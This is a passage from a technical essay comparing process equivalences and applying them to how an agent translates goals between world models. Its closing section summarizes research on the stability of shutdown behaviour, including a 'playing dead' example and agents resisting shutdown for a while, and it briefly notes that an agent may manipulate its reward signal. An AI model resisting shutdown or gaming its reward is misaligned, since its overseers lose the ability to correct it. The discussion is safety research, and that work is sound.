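- a difference between two programs counts only if some larger system containing them produces different completed traces;
- the larger systems to consider are those whose operators follow GSOS rules.

By their theorem, ready simulation equivalence makes exactly the distinctions that matter, and bisimulation makes too many. Van Glabbeek accepts ready simulation as a possible alternative to bisimulation for anyone who wants a safe choice, but he adds that the limit of observable behavior is much harder to find when processes have silent steps.

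Critics can argue that GSOS rules allow too few operators or too many. Groote and Vaandrager's rules, which may look several steps ahead, lead to 2-nested simulation instead of ready simulation, so the resulting equivalence depends on the rule format. But GSOS rules also let a larger system copy a running process, which the buyer of a vending machine can't do. If we forbid copying, ready simulation is too fine, because it distinguishes the two employers in pair B, which only copying can tell apart.

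A defender of bisimulation can also accept both premises and keep using it. Bisimilar programs are ready simulation equivalent, so a bisimulation proves that nobody will see a difference between them. Bloom and colleagues dispute only the inference from "not bisimilar" to "incorrect".

### The case for traces

The dispute between linear time and branching time goes back to the early 1980s. Vardi (2011), in *Branching vs. Linear Time*, describes a widespread belief that trace-based semantics can't express enough, and argues against it from three principles:

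- Two processes are equivalent if no context, meaning no larger system around them, behaves differently with one than with the other.
- The description of a process specifies every relevant aspect of its behavior.
- Whatever we can observe about a process shows up in its inputs and outputs.

Vardi applies the principles to transducers, state machines that read inputs and write outputs, and concludes that the principles leave only one equivalence, which is based on traces. *Trace Semantics is Fully Abstract* (Nain and Vardi, 2009) extends the result from nondeterministic transducers to probabilistic and asynchronous ones.

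We can reconstruct the core of the argument for the nondeterministic case. Suppose p and q have the same traces, and connect p to a context C by wires that carry p's inputs and outputs. In any run of the combined system, p produces a trace. Since q has the same trace, it can replace p in that run, receiving the same inputs and giving the same outputs. C gets no other information about p, so it can continue as before. The system can therefore do with q everything it can do with p. Conversely, if p and q have different traces, a context that only passes inputs and outputs through will reveal the difference.

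The same reasoning fails for completed traces when processes run in step, because ab+ac can get stuck with the partner ab while a(b+c) can't. A transducer accepts every input in every state, so a partner can't get stuck by offering the wrong input.

The remaining way of getting stuck is the reason a full description must include how outputs depend on inputs. Suppose machine J chooses a bit and outputs it. Machine K also chooses a bit, but outputs the opposite bit whenever its input is 1. Each machine can produce either output for either input, so they have the same traces. Now connect each machine's output to its own input, with no delay. J receives the bit it sends. If K has chosen 1, its output must be the opposite of its input, but the wire makes them equal, so K has no possible next step. We can rule out such loops only if K's description states that its output at each moment depends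 on its input at that moment.

### Testing the principles on pair A

If pair A is the pair of vending machines, the principle of full description is mostly enough to separate them. The term ab+ac doesn't specify what happens when a customer asks for coffee and only tea is left. Once we add the machine's response to the description, the two machines have different traces, so we no longer need failures equivalence to tell them apart. Bloom and colleagues note that CCS and CSP share the premise that a tree of actions fully determines the meaning of a process. Vardi's principle conflicts with this premise if the tree leaves out something relevant.

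But there are several ways to complete the description, and they lead to different equivalences on the original processes.

| Response to a request for a missing drink | Trace equivalence then amounts to | ab+ac and ab+ac+a | ab+ac and ab+ac+a(b+c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the machine jams for good | traces and single refusals | same | same |
| nothing happens, and the customer may try again | failure traces | differ | same |
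| nothing happens, and a screen always lists the available drinks | ready traces | differ | differ |

Asking for a full description therefore moves the choice of an equivalence into the choice of a description. A supporter of traces can reply that the choice belongs there, because a person who knows the machine can find out what it does with a wrong request without a theory of observers. This reply is good for a finished machine but weaker for a design in which nobody has settled the response yet. A finer equivalence is useful for such a design, because GSOS rules can define each completion in the table, so two designs that are ready simulation equivalent will have the same traces whichever of these responses the builder chooses.

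If pair A is the coin under the cup, the principles lead to a different result. The input is lifting the cup, and the output is heads or tails. The spinning coin and the landed coin have the same traces, and no wiring of inputs and outputs separates them, so they are equivalent. If the time of landing is a relevant fact about the coin, the full description has to include it, for instance as an audible thud, and then the traces differ.

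This makes the position hard to refute, since every difference an opponent calls relevant becomes an output, but it also means the theorem doesn't tell us which outputs to include. *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder* takes a linear-time view with richer records, specifying a system as a set of sequences of states. If the state includes the position of the coin, the two coins have different sequences. This view lets us choose how to divide the system into processes. In the paper's example, a producer passes items to a consumer through N buffers. We can describe this system as two processes, or as N processes, one for each buffer, and the resulting programs are equivalent although they look different.

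Vardi and Bloom's group come closest to agreeing on the principle about contexts. Both count a difference between two systems only if it shows up when the systems are placed inside a larger one, but they disagree about which larger systems to allow. GSOS operators may copy the coin after the toss, which can reveal that it was still spinning, but wires can't copy anything. Adding probabilities doesn't change this, since the early and late employers with even odds also differ only when copied.

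### Who tests a world model

In these arguments, the environment is whatever interacts with the process. If the process is a world model, its environment is the agent, even though the model represents the agent's own surroundings. The agent compares the model's predictions with what happens when it acts in the world, and it runs the model in its memory to make plans. The agent can do much more to the model than to the world.

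| What the agent can do | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| live through one history | which models don't allow that history |
| start again from the same state many times | the traces, and estimates of their probabilities |
| copy the current state and continue from each copy | simulation formulas, and estimates that separate states that aren't probabilistically bisimilar |
| list all states and arrows | everything down to isomorphism |

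The table assumes that every action gets a response. An agent acting in the real world is usually in the top row, or in the second row if it can repeat an experiment under the same conditions. It is in the third row if it has a simulator it can run but not inspect, and in the last row if it has a model it built itself.

Restarting differs from copying mid-run, because an agent that reapplies to the early employer gets a fresh decision each time and so sees both answers, just as it does with the late employer. Copying also depends on what the copy contains. Many simulators get their random outcomes from a number generator whose current state determines its next results. If the agent copies that state too, both copies of a spinning coin land on the same face, as if the coin had already landed when it was copied.

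The difference in powers can mislead a planner. Suppose the agent may bet on the coin after the toss. Its planner copies the model, lifts the cup in the copy, and bets on the face it finds. This plan wins every bet in a model where the coin has already landed, and half the bets in a model where it is still spinning. In the real world the agent can't look under a copy of the cup, so it wins half the bets whichever model is right. The planner has found a difference between the models that doesn't affect any plan the agent could carry out. To avoid this mistake, the planner must choose each action using only past actions and observations. Trace equivalent models then give every plan the same possible results.

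### The five arguments applied to world models

Van Glabbeek's premise that the right equivalence depends on the application still holds, but an agent uses its world model for more than one purpose. Whether a model fits the world depends only on its traces, because traces are all the agent can observe. Whether a new model can replace an old one inside a planner depends on what the planner does with its models. The planner that looks under copied cups needs at least simulation equivalence, although it would be better to repair the planner.

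The argument for using the coarsest adequate equivalence therefore supports using traces to predict what the agent's actions will lead to. If the agent can list the states of both models, it can use Valmari's shortcut and try partition refinement before the subset construction. It can't do this if one model is a trained neural network that it can only query, because it has no list of that model's arrows to use for the refinement. It can still search for a sequence on which the models differ, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

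The case for a finer equivalence rests on the assumption that the tester may gain new abilities, which is plausible for an agent that may acquire new instruments. With a transparent cup, the landed coin and the spinning coin have different traces. An agent that had merged the two models because they were trace equivalent would have to work out again which to keep, while one that used bisimulation would already have kept them separate. But a new instrument changes the labels on the arrows, and any equivalence that ignores some differences can fail when that happens. For example, the turnstile with two interchangeable latches is bisimilar to a turnstile with one, but a sensor that detects which latch opened distinguishes them.

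Each of Bloom and colleagues' two premises fails for world models in a different situation. An agent testing the world can't copy it, so ready simulation is too fine. An agent examining its own models isn't restricted to completed traces, so ready simulation is too coarse. For example, an agent that lists the arrows of abc+a(bc+bd) and a(bc+bd) can see that only the first employer ever commits to an offer on receiving the application. The argument does fit an intermediate case, a simulator that the agent can copy and run but not open, and that refuses actions that are impossible in the current state.

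Vardi's principles fit an acting agent better than they fit most processes. De Blanc's models give an observation after every action, as a full description requires. The agent affects the world only through its actions and learns about it only through its observations. The principles fail in two cases. First, a planner that copies its model is a context that no wiring can reproduce. Second, a description can be complete for one agent but not for two. The door game with one prize and the game with independent prizes have the same traces if only one contestant plays. If a second contestant may open the other door, a full description has to include that door, and the traces differ.

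If two models have the same traces and the agent's instruments don't change, no history the agent observes can favor one model over the other, even if they disagree about when outcomes are settled. Any preference between them must come from something else, such as simplicity or the method that produced them. An agent that accepts a new model only if it is bisimilar to the old one would therefore reject some models over differences it has no evidence about. That could still be reasonable if one of its goals refers to those differences.

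## Which goals survive translation between world models

Suppose an agent's goal gives a value U(s) to each state s of its old model, and the agent then adopts a new model. An equivalence carries the goal over without ambiguity if two conditions hold:

- Invariance: U(s) = U(s′) whenever the old states s and s′ are equivalent.
- Coverage: every new state that the agent can reach is equivalent to some old state.

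We can then give each new state the value of any old state equivalent to it. Coverage ensures that there is one. If there are several, they are equivalent to each other, so they have the same value by invariance.

The turnstile shows how invariance can fail. Suppose the old model records whether the number of visitors is even or odd, and the agent wants it to be even. In the new model, which has only two states, "closed" is bisimilar to both "closed, even" and "closed, odd". The agent values these two old states differently, so its goal doesn't carry over to the new model, although a goal of keeping the turnstile open does.

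A finer equivalence treats fewer old states as equivalent, so more goals are invariant, but it also leaves more new states without an equivalent old state. Suppose an agent's old model of an employer is abc+a(bc+b) and its new model is a(bc+b), where a is the application, b the interview and c an offer. The old model has five states, so there are 2⁵ = 32 goals that give each state the value 0 or 1.

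| Equivalence | Old states it identifies | Invariant goals | New states without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | bc and bc+b | 16 of 32 | none |
| Completed traces | none | 32 of 32 | none |
| Bisimulation | none | 32 of 32 | a(bc+b) |

Under trace equivalence, the agent can't keep the goal of reaching a state where silence is impossible, because that goal assigns value to bc but not to bc+b, which have the same traces. Under bisimulation, the agent can keep any goal, but the new model's start state gets no value. In this example, completed trace equivalence lets the agent keep the goal and gives the start state a value, as does every equivalence between completed traces and 2-nested simulation.

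### The coarsest equivalence for each goal

Under many goals, a state is valuable if its process has some property. An equivalence preserves such a goal if it never identifies a process that has the property with one that lacks it. For each goal, the table lists the coarsest equivalences that preserve it, chosen from tree equivalence and the eleven equivalences in the spectrum. The action "stop" means pressing a stop button. The last column shows one process that has the property and one that lacks it. Every one of these equivalences that fails to preserve the goal identifies the two processes.

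| Goal | Condition | Coarsest equivalences that preserve it | Pair that the others identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| c can happen at some point | some trace contains c | traces | none |
| the process never gets stuck | there are no completed traces | completed traces | X and X+a, where X = aX |
| after every a, the stop button works | ⟨a, {stop}⟩ is not a failure pair | failures | a(b+stop) and a(b+stop)+ab |
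| after every a and b, c is possible | ⟨ab, {c}⟩ is not a failure pair | failures | ab(c+d) and ab(c+d)+abd |
| some a leaves both c and d open | a(c⊤ ∧ d⊤) | readiness, simulation | ac+ad and ac+ad+a(c+d) |
| some a leaves both bc and bd open | a(bc⊤ ∧ bd⊤) | possible futures, simulation | abc+abd and a(bc+bd) |
| after some a, every b leaves c possible | a¬b¬c⊤ | bisimulation | a(bc+b) and abc+a(bc+b) |
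| there are two ways to do a | two a-arrows leave the start | tree equivalence | a+a and a |

Two of the goals have no single coarsest equivalence that preserves them. For example, *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* points out that the formula a(c⊤ ∧ d⊤) belongs to the languages of both readiness and simulation. Neither equivalence is finer than the other, so an agent with this goal can compare its models using whichever is more convenient.

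Changing one word in a goal can change which equivalence preserves it. "After every a, every b leaves c possible" only rules out refusing c after a run of a then b, so failures equivalence preserves it. For "after some a, every b leaves c possible", we need bisimulation.

van Glabbeek (2010), in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties*, works out what whole classes of goals need. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. We can describe it by a set B of finite sequences, and a process satisfies it if none of its traces is in B. We already know that comparing traces is enough to preserve such guarantees. To preserve all of them, it is also necessary, because we can choose B to contain every sequence that is not a trace of p. The process p satisfies this property, and any other process satisfies it only if all its traces are traces of p.

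A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so every complete run must pass through some sequence in a set G. A complete run ends in deadlock, performs infinitely many visible actions, or runs silently forever after some point. Comparing complete runs is enough to preserve liveness goals if an agent uses each model alone, but an agent that connects models to other models must also compare their refusals. Van Glabbeek proves that the coarsest compositional comparison that preserves all liveness properties uses failures, infinite traces and divergences. This comparison treats a process that may run silently forever as able to do anything from then on, since any liveness goal it hasn't reached by that point may already have failed.

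### Goals about histories and goals about hidden states

If the start states of two models are bisimilar, coverage is automatic, because each step in one model has a matching step in the other that leads to a bisimilar state. Every reachable state therefore has a partner. No coarser equivalence can guarantee a partner after every matching step, because any equivalence that does is itself a bisimulation.

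Trace equivalence between two models doesn't give a map between their states. Suppose the old model is the early employer, abc+abd, and the new one is the late employer, a(bc+bd), where d is a rejection. The models have the same traces, but the new state bc+bd is not trace equivalent to any old state. After the application, the set of possible old states {bc, bd} corresponds to the set of possible new states {bc+bd}. If the old goal gives bc the value 1 and bd the value 0, trace equivalence doesn't determine the value of bc+bd. The problem doesn't arise if both models are deterministic, because each set then has one member and, by Park's theorem, the matched states are bisimilar.

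A goal stated in terms of the agent's actions and observations needs no map. Let h = a₁o₁…aₙoₙ be a history, and let u(h) be its value. A policy π chooses each action aₜ with a probability that depends on the earlier history hₜ₋₁, and a model M gives each observation oₜ a probability that depends on hₜ₋₁ and aₜ. The probability of h is the product of all these numbers:

P(h) = [π(a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · …] × [M(o₁ | a₁) · M(o₂ | h₁, a₂) · …].

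The expected utility of a policy is the sum of P(h)u(h) over all histories h of length n, where P(h) is the probability of h under that policy and u(h) is the utility of h. If two models give every history the same probability under every policy, then every policy has the same expected utility in both models, so the best policies are also the same. This extends to discounted sums of bounded rewards over an endless future if each reward depends only on the history so far, because the expected reward at each step is the same in both models.

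The right-hand bracket is the probability of h when the agent performs a₁, …, aₙ regardless of what it observes. So if the models agree for every fixed sequence of actions, they agree for every policy.

The converse also holds. If some history h has different probabilities in the two models under some policy, then a goal that assigns utility 1 to h and 0 to every other history has different expected utilities in the two models under that policy. Equality of history probabilities is therefore the coarsest equivalence that preserves the expected utilities of all history goals. This is a form of reward testing in which the agent is the tester and the model has no choices for a scheduler to resolve.

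Defining goals on observations would avoid ontological crises. De Blanc notes that Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this, since it maximizes the values it receives through a reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it.

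An agent can also convert a goal about hidden states into a history goal by using its old model to estimate the state:

u(h) = the sum over old states s of P_old(s | h) · U(s).

If the early employer makes offers half the time, u is 1/2 after the application. An agent that switches to the late employer's model can then give bc+bd the value 1/2, which trace equivalence alone couldn't supply. But the formula gives no value for a history that the old model rules out. For example, an agent might believe it is at the left end of a four-cell corridor, move right three times and still see a middle cell.

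### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, stated in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, which may not mention atoms, it has to translate its goal. De Blanc proposes doing this with a function φ from new states to old ones. If U is the old goal, the new goal U∘φ gives each new state t the value U(φ(t)).

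The function φ may give each new state a probability distribution over old states, in which case the value of a new state is the average of U under that distribution. We can write φ as a matrix with one row for each old state and one column for each new state. De Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. φ should be an isomorphism if the models are isomorphic, and nearly one if they are nearly isomorphic.

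To find such a φ, he introduces a map in the opposite direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it need not be a true inverse. He then asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the matrices of observation probabilities. To predict the result of x in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, perform x there and translate the result back. The matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ describes this detour, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ, A₀φ to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies the observation matrices by an extra map, which doesn't fit their dimensions, but the text describes the comparisons given here.)

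De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum of P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i. If P is certain of one outcome, this is −log of the probability that Q gives to that outcome. He looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the sum of the divergences over all columns of all the matrices.

In his example of the four-cell and five-cell corridors, the agent's goal is to stand at the right end. If it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Exact equivalence can't translate this goal, or any other, because no cell of one corridor is equivalent to any cell of the other. From any cell in either corridor, moving left four times takes the agent to the left end. Moving right three times then takes it to the right end only if it is in the four-cell corridor. No two cells from different corridors therefore have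 the same traces, so no equivalence in the spectrum relates them. An agent that required exact equivalence would have to give up a goal that seems easy to translate.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and repeatedly made small changes that improved the total. It found several local optima. The table shows φ from the best of ten runs. To illustrate the criterion, the table also gives the probability that the detour through the old model assigns to the agent's true position after a move right. We can calculate these probabilities from his matrices.

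| New cell | φ sends it to | True cell after moving right | Probability from the detour | Step at which the matched old cell can first give a different observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.715 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.283 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 4 | 0.360 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

For example, from new cell 3 the detour passes through old cell 2 about half the time. Moving right from there leads to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ sends to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, so this route reaches new cell 4 with probability about 0.36.

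The last column gives a separate check on φ. Among the old cells with the same current view, φ always maps a new cell to the one whose later observations match the new cell's for the most steps. Old cells 2 and 3 are equally poor matches for new cell 3, because the agent can reach an end in one step from either of them but not from new cell 3. The program split the probability almost evenly between the two.

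The goal of standing in old cell 4 translates as we would expect, with new cell 5 getting the value 1 and the rest getting 0. The goal of standing in old cell 2 translates less clearly. New cell 2 gets 1 and new cell 3 gets about 0.5, although the old goal gave every cell either 0 or 1. If the agent translates this goal back to the four-cell corridor, old cell 2 gets 0.851 and old cell 3 gets 0.142. Exact bisimulation doesn't cause this kind of drift.

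De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true in the four-cell corridor, where each middle cell returns to itself with probability about 0.85, but not in the five-cell corridor, where the probability for the middle cell is only 0.276.

In an early discussion thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter calls the search for specific algorithms premature, given how many philosophical problems the choice of an ontology involves. Another asks why de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if we swap its two arguments. De Blanc adds the comparisons in both directions, so the total is the same whichever model we call old. But the divergence is infinite if a translation rules out something that can happen, so the method avoids such translations however well they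 fit otherwise, and a different measure could lead to different translations.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally practical for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same actions, observations and time steps.

### Symmetric models

Even when two world models are isomorphic, the translation of a goal can be ambiguous. Suppose a model has two rooms that look the same, and the only action is to walk through the door between them. The agent wants to be in room 1. Its new model is a copy in which the rooms are named P and Q. We can match room 1 with P and room 2 with Q, or the other way round, and both matchings are isomorphisms. The goal becomes "be in P" under the first matching and "be in Q" under the second.

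De Blanc's criterion can't choose between the two matchings, since the total divergence is zero for both. It also rules out the compromise of sending each room to each of its two possible counterparts with probability 1/2, because the detour would then give the true room a probability of only 1/2 after each step. So the program's answer would depend on its random starting point.

The two rooms are bisimilar, so the goal fails the invariance condition. More generally, any isomorphism from a model to itself relates each state to a bisimilar one, so a goal that is invariant under bisimulation has the same translation whichever isomorphism we use. An agent that wants to be in a specific room out of two indistinguishable ones needs another fact to identify it. The agent's current position is enough if it knows that position in both models.

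### Natural latents

De Blanc starts from two particular models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask which hidden quantities will have a counterpart in any model another agent might use. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observations X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, Λ_A and Λ_B. They assume each latent mediates between the observations, meaning X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two batches of rolls of the same die, the die's bias mediates between them.

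Alice's latent Λ_A is natural if it also meets a redundancy condition, namely that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. By the main theorem, Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Bob's latent Λ_B, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when Λ_A is natural.

In the exact case, suppose Λ_A is natural, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the value of Bob's latent determines Λ_A. For the converse, suppose Λ_A is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Λ_A is a function of X₁. By the same argument, it is a function of X₂.

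A goal about a natural latent thus carries over to Bob's model. Although the latent is hidden, X₁ alone determines it, so the goal is also about observations and survives translation as history goals do.

Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and chunks that are far enough apart are nearly independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's classical robot could therefore expect to keep its temperature goal in a quantum model, if the new model makes the same predictions about two distant chunks and explains everything they have in common. The theorem does not guarantee this for a goal about the path of a single atom.

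The theorem also applies to the coin under the cup. Suppose two people look under the cup, one after the other, and always see the same face as each other. Any latent that mediates between the two looks must determine the face. In the model where the coin has already landed, the latent can be the face, and in the model where it is still spinning, the latent can be the result of the first look. A goal that the coin show heads carries over between these models, but a goal that the coin land before anyone looks does not.

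The theorem still holds approximately if the conditions do. Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far the conditions fail. If mediation fails by ε and each redundancy condition by δ, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty left about Alice's. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Someone who sees one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the majority in the other, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

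A small number of bits doesn't always mean a small loss of utility. If Alice's latent takes an unexpected value with probability 0.001, the uncertainty is about 0.011 bits. But if that value is a disaster with utility −1,000,000, a translation that misses it is wrong by 1,000 in expected utility.

The theorem also applies only to observations that have a natural latent, and some pairs have none. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂ and on the probabilities of both. The agents in the two corridors disagree about what a walk from end to end will show, so the theorem doesn't apply to those observations. Where it does apply, the theorem proves only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. As Wentworth and Lorell note, the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

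### Shutdown in nearly bisimilar environments

If two models are close but not equivalent, an agent may also want to know whether its behavior will stay roughly the same. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study this for one behavior, allowing shutdown. They use Markov decision processes in which some states count as safe, for instance because the agent has switched off, and no action leads out of the safe states. A process is (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts.

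They compare states by a bisimulation distance, which is small if two states have similar rewards and lead to similar states:

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)).

Here R is the reward, P is the distribution over next states, and c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to 1. W is the least average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Two states have distance 0 exactly when they are probabilistically bisimilar. The paper informally describes two systems as bisimilar if each can simulate the other, which fits the weaker simulation equivalence, but the theorem relies on the distance. Two models are within δ of each other if every state of each model is within δ of some state of the other, which is an approximate form of coverage.

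The theorem states that if a process is (N, ε)-safe, there is some δ such that any process within δ of it is (N+1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are isolated. Safe states are isolated if every other state is more than √δ from each of them.

The isolation condition is necessary because of what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They start from a process in which an agent shuts down, and redirect every transition into the shutdown state to a new state, where the agent collects almost no reward and does almost nothing, but has a tiny chance at each step of returning to the rest of the process. The new process can be as close to the old one as we like, but no near-optimal policy ever reaches the real shutdown state.

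This example shows less about the agent's choices than its name suggests, because every arrow to the shutdown state now leads elsewhere and no policy could reach it. It does show that the distance barely changes when an off-switch stops working. If we kept both states and let the agent choose between them, some near-optimal policies would still shut down, since the imitation is worth only slightly more. But others would play dead, so the process still wouldn't be safe by the paper's definition.

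We can read isolation as an approximate form of invariance. A state in which an agent earns nothing and can do nothing forever is bisimilar to shutdown. If the designers don't count that state as safe, "reach a safe state" is not an invariant goal. Isolation rules out unsafe states that are bisimilar to shutdown, or nearly so.

The theorem also assumes that somebody has already translated the goal. Both processes come with rewards, and the distance counts any difference between those rewards. The theorem shows that if the translation is accurate enough, an agent that would shut down in the old model will also do so in the new one, but it doesn't determine what the agent's goal means in the new model.

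Gunter and colleagues note that the theorem's δ may be extremely small, and that an agent may resist shutdown for a while and still reach a safe state within N steps on average. They add that giving every step a 1/N chance of shutdown makes any process safe by this definition. For large N this is a tiny change, and they say it is not an adequate solution to AI safety.

They also prove a result for a fixed policy, such as a language model's, whose rewards we may not know. They represent each state partly by a point in the space the model uses to encode its inputs, and they compare processes by how far these points move and how much the transition probabilities change. A small enough change can only slightly lower the probability that the agent eventually shuts down. The bound on this drop depends on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still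 possible. A λ close to 1 means the agent takes a long time to leave these states. With one safe state, the probability can fall by at most (1/(1−λ)) · (1 + 1/(1−λ)) times the size of the change, which is 110 times for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 times for λ = 0.99. A test in one environment therefore guarantees less about a similar one when the agent is slow to shut down.
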